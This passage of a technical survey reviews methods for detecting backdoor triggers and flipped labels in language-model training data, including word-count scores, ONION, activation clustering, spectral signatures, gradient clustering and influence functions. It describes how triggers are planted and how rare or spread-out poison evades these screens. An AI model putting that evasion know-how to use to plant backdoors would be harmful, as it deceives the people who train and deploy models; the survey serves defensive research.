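They tested the score on SST2, a dataset of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. They inserted "Seriously." into 5 percent of the positive reviews, about 180 of them, and left the labels unchanged. The table shows some of the ten highest-scoring words. In a follow-up test, they added each word to the negative reviews, and the last column shows how often the fine-tuned model then called those reviews positive.

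| Word | Count in positive reviews | Count in negative reviews | LLR | Negative reviews called positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 91% |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54% |
| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1% |
| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 40% |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 47% |
| hilarious | 24 | 3 | 1.93 | 46% |

For "seriously", the raw ratio is 185/11, or 16.8. Adjusting for the larger number of words in the positive reviews brings it to 15, and the logarithm of 15 is 2.71. The other words in the table are ordinary signs of a good review, except "portrait", which is there by chance. The follow-up test helps separate them from the trigger, but it requires a model trained on the suspect data.

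Rarer poison is harder to find this way. When Raghuram and colleagues instead put the trigger in negative reviews and changed their labels to positive, 17 poisoned reviews (0.5 percent of the negative ones) were enough for an attack success rate above 95 percent. The trigger then ranked only 639th among the words most typical of negative reviews. Its place on that list suggests that they counted by original sentiment, but a screener would have only the altered labels. With those labels, the counts would be about 21 positive and 11 negative, for a score near 0.5, which wouldn't stand out either.

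An attacker can also spread the poisoned examples across synonyms, such as "seriously", "honestly" and "earnestly", so that each appears less often. Counting pairs and triples of words makes it easier to find a trigger phrase made of ordinary words, but produces a much longer list of candidates.

Open-ended answers don't come with labels, so a screener can instead check each answer for a yes-or-no property, such as whether it contains a link, refuses the request or names a company, and look for prompt words that predict that property. This only works for behaviours that someone thought to check.

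Preference pairs allow a simpler comparison between the words in chosen and rejected answers. Suppose "Tesla" occurs 50 times in the chosen answers of a clean dataset and 50 times in the rejected ones, and an attacker rewrites 250 chosen answers to mention it once each, as Fu and colleagues did on a larger scale. The word now occurs 300 times in chosen answers and 50 times in rejected ones, which gives a score of about 1.8. The same comparison would miss their other attack, which swapped the labels on pairs whose prompts contained the trigger, because both answers in a pair share the prompt.

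### Perplexity filters and repeated answers

Some triggers are odd enough to spot in a single example. The ONION filter removes the words of a text one at a time and checks whether a language model finds the remainder more natural. The suspicion score for word $i$ is

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. A stray "cf" in the middle of a question should raise the perplexity sharply, so removing it gives a high score. Raghuram and colleagues note that the method may not work for a trigger that is an innocuous, grammatical phrase. Names, code and misspellings can also produce high scores in clean text.

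*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION and other backdoor defences on Llama-2-7B, using four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger: rare tokens, a full sentence, words placed in separate parts of the prompt, and a rewrite of the prompt in the style of the Bible. With ONION, the backdoor still worked on more than 80 percent of triggered prompts in 11 of the 16 combinations. The Biblical style survived on all four datasets, probably because no single word carries it. ONION also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 percentage points. The test used ONION to delete suspicious words from prompts and didn't measure its recall in flagging training examples, but a filter that leaves the trigger in place would probably do poorly at that too.

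A screener can check answers for repetition without a language model, either by counting long word sequences that recur across answers or by grouping answers by wording, as RFTC does in its second stage. A group of similar answers to unrelated prompts is suspicious. However, refusals, disclaimers and standard greetings also form such groups in clean data, so poisoned examples that teach needless refusals could go unnoticed among them.

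### Activation clustering

A model's internal response to a text may reveal poisoning even when the wording doesn't. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, usually the activations of a late layer. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering for classifiers. The method is based on the idea that a backdoored model gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. For example, the model labels a real negative review as negative because of its complaints, but a poisoned one because of its trigger.

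The method trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every example. It then groups the activations by label, reduces each group to about ten dimensions and splits it into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.

K-means always produces two clusters, even when there is no poison, so a further test is needed to tell whether either is suspicious. One test is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while the smaller cluster's share of a poisoned class usually matched the share of poison. Another is the silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the other. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 in clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 in poisoned ones, so the ranges overlap slightly. The most reliable test was to retrain the classifier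 without one cluster and then use it to label the examples in that cluster. The retrained classifier assigned most poisoned examples to their original class.

In the text experiment, Chen and colleagues copied positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, added the signature "travelerthehorse" and labelled the copies negative. The copies made up about 10 percent of the negative class, and the method separated them from the clean reviews without an error. This is weak evidence that the method works on text, since a simple word count would have found the signature. Subtler triggers can defeat the clustering. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a one-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, leaves the clean and poisoned activations mixed together.

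### Spectral signatures and related methods

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which the embeddings are unusually spread out. They proceed as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and compute an embedding $R(x_i)$ for each example with a given label.
2. Subtract the average embedding $\bar R$ from each one and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
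3. Find the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction in which the rows vary most.
4. Score each example by $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrain.

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so squaring the projection avoids having to know on which side the poison lies.

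The method works if the poison has enough effect on the overall spread. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples be poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average clean and average poisoned embeddings. If $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ are the covariances of the clean and poisoned groups, the covariance of the mixture is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

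The last term is the spectral signature, and it shrinks with the share of poison. Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where differences in topic raise it to 2. The poison lies 6 units from the clean data in another direction. With 5 percent poison, the variance in that direction is $1 + 0.0475 \times 36$, or 2.7, so $v$ points towards the poison. With 0.5 percent, the variance is only 1.2, so $v$ points along the topic direction instead, and clean examples about unusual subjects get the highest scores.

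Tran and colleagues prove that separation is guaranteed when the gap between the averages is at least $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}\,\sigma$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction of the data and $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. This threshold is $7.7\sigma$ at 10 percent poison and $35\sigma$ at 0.5 percent, though smaller gaps can be enough in practice.

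The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used 250 or 500 poisoned images with small coloured marks in a class of 5,000. The method removed 77 to 100 percent of the poisoned images when there were 250, and nearly all when there were 500. It also removes many clean images, because the screener doesn't know which class the attacker chose and has to screen all ten. Removing 375 images from each class means discarding 3,750, of which at most 250 are poisoned, a precision of at most 7 percent.

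*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for natural variation in the clean data. It first estimates the clean data's average and covariance with statistics that a minority of bad points can't distort much. It then rescales the embeddings so that clean data varies about equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example above, this would reduce the variance due to topic from 2 to 1, and the poison's 1.2 would again be the largest. An ordinary covariance estimate would include the poison's own contribution, so whitening with it would erase the signal. Hayase and colleagues report that the method removed the backdoor completely whenever their benchmark attacks succeeded, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

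Isolation forests are a general-purpose alternative. Each tree splits the data at a random cut-off on a random feature, and repeats this until every example is alone. Examples that need few splits on average across many trees count as anomalies. Trees are commonly built from random samples of 256 examples. If 10 percent of the data is poisoned, a sample contains about 26 poisoned examples, which take many splits to separate if they lie close together. At 0.5 percent, it contains one or two, which are easier to isolate. Isolation forests may therefore suit rare poison better than k-means does, but they isolate harmless outliers, such as the only French poem in the dataset, just as quickly. Embeddings also need compressing first, because poisoned examples will seldom differ from clean ones on a feature chosen at random from thousands.

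### Why open-ended answers make this harder

These embedding methods were developed for image and text classification, where every example has one of a few labels. Grouping examples by label makes poison easier to detect because it is a larger share of its group than of the whole dataset. The 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 were 5 percent of their class but only 0.5 percent of the dataset, so without labels, the gap between poisoned and clean examples needed to guarantee detection grows from 11 to 35 standard deviations. Grouping instruction pairs by task or topic recovers some of this advantage if the attacker targeted one topic, but not if the trigger is spread across many.

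Clean answers to open-ended prompts also vary far more than photographs of birds. The method tolerates some variety, since Tran and colleagues still removed nearly all the poison after combining cats and dogs into one class. A general instruction dataset, which may contain recipes, proofs and apologies, is a much harder case.

CUBE trains the target model on the suspect data for one epoch, clusters the final hidden states and discards the outliers. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets in which 10 percent of the examples were poisoned. CUBE caught every poisoned example, but its low precision implies that it also flagged between about 10 and 66 percent of the clean ones.

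Lower poison rates would make poisoned examples harder to detect. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on code models succeeded completely even at a 1 percent poison rate.

### GraCeFul: clustering the gradients

Wu and colleagues used gradients instead of hidden states. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. Influence functions use gradients to estimate an example's effect on chosen test cases, but this method only compares training examples with one another. The idea is that a backdoor should pull the weights in a distinctive and consistent direction because it is a much simpler rule than the real task, with many different prompts leading to the same added output.

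GraCeFul, their method, uses the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For example $i$, with $T$ answer tokens, this gradient is

$$G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $p_t$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to each possible token, $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the actual token and zeros elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, the matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

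A discrete cosine transform then rewrites this matrix as a sum of waves, from slowly varying to rapidly varying, much as image compression does. GraCeFul keeps the slowest-varying eighth in each dimension, or 1/64 of the numbers, and compresses these to 32 numbers. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, sorts the examples into two clusters, and GraCeFul discards the smaller one.

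It isn't obvious why slow waves should carry the signal, because the rows follow the vocabulary's largely arbitrary numbering. The transform may mainly be a convenient way to compress the gradient.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on WebQA (3,401 training examples) and on samples of 5,000 from FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA. They used three attacks, whose triggers were rare tokens, a sentence about a 3D film, and two separate words. Each poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by an invitation to click on a malicious link. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the method found 87 to 89 percent of the poisoned examples in WebQA and 98 to 100 percent in the other datasets. The reported scores imply no false positives. After filtering, the backdoor never worked, although 37 to 43 poisoned examples remained in WebQA. Results on a second model, Vicuna-7B, were similar.

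Screening CoQA took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE and about 250 for fine-tuning. But the gradients take up a lot of memory, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

All the poisoned answers in this test ended with the same words, so a search for repeated phrases would have found every one of them without a model. The results show that gradients can pick out a repeated output, but not that they can find poison a text search would miss.

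### GradSentry: scoring each gradient alone

Zhao and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't need a cluster to form. GradSentry starts from the same output-layer gradient, keeps the first eighth of the rows and columns, and computes the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$. These measure how strongly the gradient acts in each of its main directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $q_1,\dots,q_{16}$, and the score is their normalised entropy:

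$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j.$$

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four directions, for instance, shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent would give 0.42, while 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would give 0.92. GradSentry plots the distribution of scores, puts the cut-off in the valley between the two peaks, and flags everything above it. If there is no clear valley, it uses a cut-off of 0.7.

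Zhao and colleagues used the same four datasets, four triggers and kind of added link as in their test of ONION. The table gives their results for both gradient methods on Llama-2-7B. The false positive rates were calculated from the published recall and F1 scores (F1 combines recall and precision). The last two columns come from a separate test on data with no poison.

| Dataset | GraCeFul: recall | GraCeFul: false positives | GradSentry: recall | GradSentry: false positives | GraCeFul: removed from clean data | GradSentry: removed from clean data |
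|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89–90% | 0% | 100% | 8–10% | 48% | 11% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 0% | 100% | under 0.1% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| CoQA | 99–100% | 0% | 100% | under 0.1% | 22% | under 0.1% |
| NQ | 98–100% | 0% | 100% | about 0.6% | 8% | 0.6% |

GraCeFul kept every clean example in tests on poisoned data, but it discards clean examples when there is no poison. It still makes two clusters and removes the smaller one, which for WebQA was nearly half the data. The same could happen when poison is too rare to form its own cluster. If more than half the data is poisoned, the smaller cluster is the clean one, so GraCeFul discards the clean examples and keeps the poisoned ones.

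GradSentry's recall stayed at 100 percent for every poison rate from 1 to 90 percent, but its precision fell to an average of roughly 70 percent at rates of 5 percent or less. With 250 poisoned examples among 50,000, a lower rate than any tested, precision would depend almost entirely on the clean data. Assuming full recall, precision would be about 89 percent if the clean examples behaved like those in CoQA and 5 percent if they behaved like those in WebQA. The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, so it could score all 50,000 examples in 17 to 42 minutes.

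Zhao and colleagues explain that poisoned examples have high entropy because they must both preserve the normal answer and teach the model the link to the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more directions. A clean example reinforces what the model mostly knows already.

Answer length is a simpler explanation. Each answer token adds one term to the sum for $G_i$, and a sum of $T$ such terms has at most $T$ non-zero singular values. Wu and colleagues report that clean answers in these datasets average about 5 tokens, and the entropy for a 5-token answer is at most $\log 5/\log 16$, or 0.58. The invitation to click adds roughly a dozen tokens, which makes an average answer long enough to fill all 16 directions. In one set of runs with Llama-2-7B, Zhao and colleagues found that the ideal cut-offs lay between about 0.75 and 0.82, and an answer needs at least 8 tokens to reach 0.75. GradSentry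 may therefore have been separating short answers from long ones. The false positives on WebQA would fit this account if some of its clean answers are long lists, which is plausible because the training prompt asks for every relevant answer.

If length is the main signal, the method could fail on ordinary instruction data, where clean answers often run to hundreds of tokens. The published tests can't show whether length is the main signal, because every attack lengthened the answer, even one designed to evade GradSentry, which padded the prompt but kept the added link. A better test would plant poisoned answers of the same length as the clean ones.

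Results also depend on the choice of layer and cut-off. GradSentry flagged nearly everything when it used gradients from middle layers, and GraCeFul failed when it used the first layer. The best cut-off for GradSentry ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 across other language models, so the fallback of 0.7 would flag many clean examples in some of them.

### Rare topics and random flips

Most of these methods can flag legitimate examples on rare topics, because such examples use unusual words, lie close together in embedding space and may produce similar gradients. Deleting every outlier would remove much of the dataset's material on minority languages or specialist subjects.

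Reviewing clusters instead of single examples helps because a reader can judge hundreds of examples at once from a cluster's main topic words and a few of its examples. Chen and colleagues listed these words for each cluster of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The poisoned cluster combined the strange signature with "good", "fun" and "funni" (a shortened form of "funny"), although its label was negative. A cluster that is unusual but harmless, such as one about Welsh grammar with sensible answers, can stay.

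Random label flips cause the opposite problem, because they form no group. If someone flips 20 percent of preference labels at random, the flipped pairs have the same mix of topics, wording and answers as the others. A score based on the text alone would flag them no more often than the rest, giving an AUC of 0.5. Flagging 2,500 of 50,000 pairs would catch about 500 flips, a precision of 20 percent, the same as random selection.

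Using gradients doesn't necessarily help. At the start of DPO training, the margin is zero, and the gradient for a pair is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\Big).$$

Swapping the two answers in a preference pair only changes the sign of its gradient. A matrix and its negative have the same singular values, so GradSentry's entropy would be identical for a correct pair and its flipped version, even if all the flipped pairs shared a trigger. GraCeFul's features keep the sign, but random flips on unrelated topics would still have little in common for it to cluster. The trial model's margin is the better tool for finding flips because its sign depends on which answer is labelled as chosen.

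Classification data is an exception. If half a dozen positive reviews are mislabelled "Negative", they resemble one another and differ from the real negative reviews, which gives embedding methods a pattern to detect. This may also explain part of these methods' success against backdoors. In the main experiments on activation clustering and spectral signatures, the poisoned examples had the wrong label as well as a trigger. With correctly labelled poison, like the mildly positive texts that Wan and colleagues planted, the methods would have only the trigger to detect.

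## Tracing harm back to examples with influence functions

Influence functions estimate whether a training example does harm, whereas anomaly detection can show only that it is unusual. The screener collects a validation set of cases that the finished model should handle well, then estimates whether giving a training example more weight would raise or lower the loss on those cases. This requires a trial model trained on the suspect data and a validation set that represents the harm.

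### From one example to a change in validation loss

Let $\ell_j(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $j$, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights that minimize the average loss over all $n$ examples. Now give example $i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\right].$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

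$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$ changes at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}(i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

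The example's gradient gives the direction in which it pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian turns that pull into a movement, which is larger where the loss is flat, and the validation gradient converts the movement into a change in loss. A positive influence means the example is harmful. Deleting it corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$ and changes the validation loss by about $-\mathcal{I}(i)/n$. Some papers use the opposite sign, so that high scores mean helpful examples.

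A small reward model shows how the sign works. Suppose it has two weights, one for accuracy and one for length, both equal to 1 after training. The margin $m$ of a preference pair is the difference in accuracy plus the difference in length, and the gradient is $-\sigma(-m)$ times those two differences. In the validation pair, the chosen answer is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter, so the margin is 0 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). The curvature is lower for length (0.05) than for accuracy (0.2) because few training pairs differ much in length.

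| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy (chosen minus rejected) | 1 | −1 |
| Difference in length | 0 | 2 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (−0.27, 0) | (0.27, −0.54) |
| Influence if the Hessian is ignored | −0.13 | 0.40 |
| Influence with the Hessian | −0.67 | 6.05 |

Pair A lowers the validation loss and pair B raises it. Both have a margin of 1, so a search for negative margins would miss B. Its margin is positive because the model has already learned to score long answers higher. Influence can expose B because the validation pair comes from outside the biased data. A single pair has a tiny effect, though. Deleting B from a set of 10,000 pairs would lower the validation loss by about 0.0006, so in practice people use the scores to rank examples.

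The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which is not true of neural networks. Implementations add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible, so the result is an approximation even without the further approximations used to save compute.

### Making it affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every trainable weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used reward models trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. That still left 42 million trainable weights, so the Hessian would take up about 7 million gigabytes.

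They used an approximation called DataInf. It replaces the Hessian with the average of $v_j v_j^\top$ over the training pairs, plus $\lambda$ on the diagonal, where $v_j$ is the gradient of pair $j$. Inverting the average is hard, but each term has a simple inverse, so DataInf averages the inverses instead:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{v_j v_j^\top}{\lambda + v_j^\top v_j}\right).$$

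Putting this into the influence formula leaves only dot products between gradients. The result is approximate, because an average of inverses differs from the inverse of an average. With one weight, $\lambda = 1$ and two gradients of 0 and 2, the exact inverse is 0.33 and DataInf gives 0.6. The worst-case error grows with the square of a layer's size. Nobody can measure the actual error on a large model, because that would require the exact calculation.

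Min and colleagues compressed and stored the gradients to avoid computing them twice. They shuffled the 42 million entries of each gradient, multiplied each entry by +1 or −1 at random, and summed the results into 65,536 bins. If every gradient gets the same shuffle and signs, the dot product of two compressed gradients stays close to that of the originals, because products of unrelated entries tend to cancel. Storage for 100,000 pairs fell from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for plain DataInf. The two methods were about equally good at detection.

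EK-FAC keeps more of the curvature. It approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately, using one small matrix for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the strength of the curvature along the main directions. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the two matrices hold about 34 million numbers, compared with 280 trillion in the layer's full block of the Hessian. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) reports that researchers at Anthropic have applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, found DataInf markedly faster than EK-FAC.

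Leaving out the Hessian and comparing gradients directly takes the least compute. LESS, a popular method of this type for instruction data, averages the cosine similarity between training and validation gradients over several checkpoints.

How much the Hessian helps is unclear. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of summaries, then removed the pairs that looked most harmful to its performance on 100 validation pairs. With the Hessian, removing 10 percent of the data raised test accuracy by at most 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Gradient similarity, which doesn't use the Hessian, did about as well as removing pairs at random. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suspect that curvature matters more for harmful examples than for helpful ones. But both methods picked out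 largely the same pairs as the worst, so the difference between their results may also be noise.

### Planted bias in preference pairs

Min and colleagues ran the clearest test of detection. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56 percent of the labels so that they marked the longer answer as preferred. In a second dataset of the same size, they flipped 4.17 percent of the labels to favour the answer that two language models had rated as more sycophantic. They then trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each dataset for four epochs.

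The validation sets contained pairs whose labels went against the bias being detected. For length bias, these were 2,629 pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer. For sycophancy, they were 171 pairs in which annotators had preferred the less sycophantic answer. Influence was compared with the model's confidence in the recorded label, the entropy of its prediction, and two measures of how far a pair's activations lie from those of the validation pairs. The precision figures below follow from the published false positive rates and the share of flipped labels.

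| | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC, confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| AUC, entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| AUC, Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| AUC, nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| False positive rate of influence at 80% recall | 34% | 51% |
| Precision of influence at 80% recall | 14% | 6% |

Influence scores detected length-biased labels much better than the other scores did, but catching 80 percent of those labels would still require flagging about 5,500 pairs to find 790. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real labelling errors, since HH-RLHF already had many before anyone flipped a label.

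Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, also picked the more helpful answer in each pair after seeing three worked examples. At each judge's false positive rate, influence functions detected 5.3 percentage points more of the length-biased pairs than GPT-4o and 25.6 more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the differences were 14.8 and 11.9 points. Giving Gemini up to 50 worked examples did not help.

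The comparison is somewhat unfair to confidence scoring, because the trial model had trained on every pair four times before scoring it and so had a chance to memorize wrong labels. Confidence scores from models that had not trained on the pairs they scored might have done better.

Length alone also explains much of the 0.80. Every planted flip favours the longer answer, so a rule that flags any pair whose chosen answer is longer would catch all of them. In the validation data, annotators preferred the longer answer in 57 percent of pairs. If the training data has the same mix, the rule would also flag about 61 percent of the unflipped pairs, for an AUC of about 0.70. That is higher than every rival score in the table, and the rule needs no model. The remaining 0.10 is a better measure of what influence adds, and sycophancy is a better test because word counts can't measure it.

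Detection depended heavily on the choice of validation set. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer answer, the AUC for length bias was 0.202, so the method ranked the biased pairs as the most helpful. Replacing the concise pairs from HH-RLHF with 145 from HelpSteer2, which has more varied prompts and answers written by a newer model, lowered the AUC from 0.800 to 0.620. The number of pairs mattered less, as 50 were nearly enough for length bias and 100 for sycophancy.

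They also applied the method to HH-RLHF with its original labels. Four annotators, including two of the study's authors, compared the two answers in each of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and in each of 100 random pairs, without seeing the labels.

| | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
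| Sycophancy: random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The flagged pairs were 3.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as random pairs for length, and 1.7 times as likely for sycophancy. This is better evidence than the planted flips, because real annotators made these errors. However, more than a third of the flagged labels were correct, so deleting every flagged pair would also discard good data.

Influence scores can also help show how an annotator's priorities differ from an expert's. In a simulation with HelpSteer2, Min and colleagues gave a careless labeller the wrong weights for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used 432 expert-labelled pairs to sort the labeller's 8,218 pairs into helpful and harmful halves, then fitted new weights that separated the two halves. The new weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8 percentage points, from about 73 percent. The simulation assumes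 that the labeller and the expert would give each answer the same four scores and differ only in how they weigh them.

### Why the most helpful pairs may not be the best

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is best to keep the pairs with the most helpful influence, using 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback and two models of about 1 billion parameters or less. They ranked the pairs by influence on 3,000 validation pairs, split them into thirds, and continued DPO training on each third separately.

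Training on the most harmful third raised the loss on 300 test pairs and pushed the average margin below zero. Training on the middle third steadily improved both. With the most helpful third, the test loss fell and then rose again while the average margin kept growing, because the model became very confident about some pairs at the expense of others. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs whose influence falls between a lower and an upper threshold. They argue that validation labels also contain errors and personal tastes, which the model may learn from pairs that match those labels too closely.

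The upper cut-off gives screeners a reason not to treat a very helpful score as proof of quality, but it does not show that pairs with such scores are mislabelled. Those pairs might also cause less overfitting when mixed with the rest of the data. Quality in this sense depends on the model, since some pairs that helped one model harmed the other.

Exact influence scores took about 10 hours for the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a substitute. They train a second model on the validation set and subtract its loss on each training pair from the first model's loss. If the second model's weights are a small step $\eta$ down the validation gradient, then

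$$\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{val}}) \approx \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta),$$

which is gradient similarity without any gradients to compute. The DPO margin was also correlated with influence, at up to 0.67. Computing both scores took five minutes. Training on the 50 to 64 percent of pairs that the combined score selected raised win rates by an average of 13.58 percent over training on everything, although no experiment measured how many wrong labels it removed.

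### Poisoned instructions

Li uses influence functions to look for backdoors in instruction data. The attack follows Wan and colleagues, with "James Bond" as the trigger and "positive" as the planted label. Li computes each training example's influence on a set of test sentences, then changes the meaning of those sentences and computes it again. An ordinary positive review should help the model on a positive test sentence and hurt it once the sentence is negated. A poisoned review links the label to the name, which is still there after negation, so the review's influence should stay strong and keep its sign.

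A single transformation, which added "Sorry, NOT" before the sentence and exclamation marks after it, flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5 percent. The run appears to be the one with 1,000 poisoned examples among 50,000. If so, random selection would have had a precision of 2 percent, and the method found 2.3 percent of the poisoned examples.

The third version of the paper combines six transformations, including negations, antonyms, paraphrases and reordered clauses. The test used 1,000 film reviews, 3.3 percent of them poisoned, and a version of T5-small, a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters.

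| Rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single transformation | 100% | 3.5% |
| High variance across transformations | 100% | 66% |
| Votes across kinds of transformation | 91% | 100% |

In this test, the single transformation must have flagged about 940 of the 1,000 reviews. The variance rule flagged 50, including all 33 poisoned reviews. Voting caught 30 of the 33 and flagged no clean ones. These are among the best detection figures for any method that uses influence, but the test was small. Even with no false alarms among 967 clean reviews, the true false positive rate could be up to 0.3 percent. In a dataset of 50,000 examples with 250 poisoned, that rate would produce about 150 false alarms, alongside 227 correct detections if voting caught the same share of poisoned examples. The paper also reports an accuracy of 95.0 percent for voting, which would mean 50 mistakes, but three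 missed reviews and no false alarms would give 99.7 percent.

There is little evidence yet that the method scales to large models. Six transformations on 1,000 samples took up to four hours on an A100 GPU, so 50,000 samples could take more than a week even with T5-small. The full method needed too much memory to run on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, a simpler threshold on that model caught every poisoned sample, but only 5.9 percent of the samples it flagged were poisoned, which implies that it flagged about 85 percent of the data. The backdoor in T5-small was also weak, raising the share of positive answers across 32 test tasks only from 62.1 to 64.4 percent.

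The transformations need a task in which meaning has an opposite. For school maths problems, Li put "What is the opposite of" in front of each question, but this reversed the influence scores less cleanly. With 1 percent poison, 6 of the top 10 examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. The opposite of a request for a recipe or a cover letter is even harder to define.

In a side result, Li found no poison among the 1,000 examples with the highest loss, which confirms that high loss is a poor guide to consistent poison. Wan and colleagues had suggested removing the highest-loss examples.

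### Scores that change between training runs

Influence scores can change from one training run to the next because the order of the data and the random starting weights differ. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits twice, swapping the order of only two images between runs. One of those images had a high influence in the first run and a much lower one in the second. Someone who deletes the highest-scoring examples from a single run may therefore remove examples that would not have mattered in another.

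Averaging an example's influence over training runs helps, but it hides how much the effect varies between runs. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Both removals raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Removing the first is safer for someone who trains once, but removing the second matters more for someone who trains many times and keeps the best model.

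The f-INE method measures how easy it is to tell training with an example from training without it. At each checkpoint, it records how well the gradient of a batch containing the example matches the gradient of a test question, and does the same for a batch without the example. This gives two sets of similarity values. A threshold that tries to separate them makes errors at rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the influence is

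$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The method uses the threshold that gives the largest value of $\mu$, positive or negative. All the measurements come from one training run.

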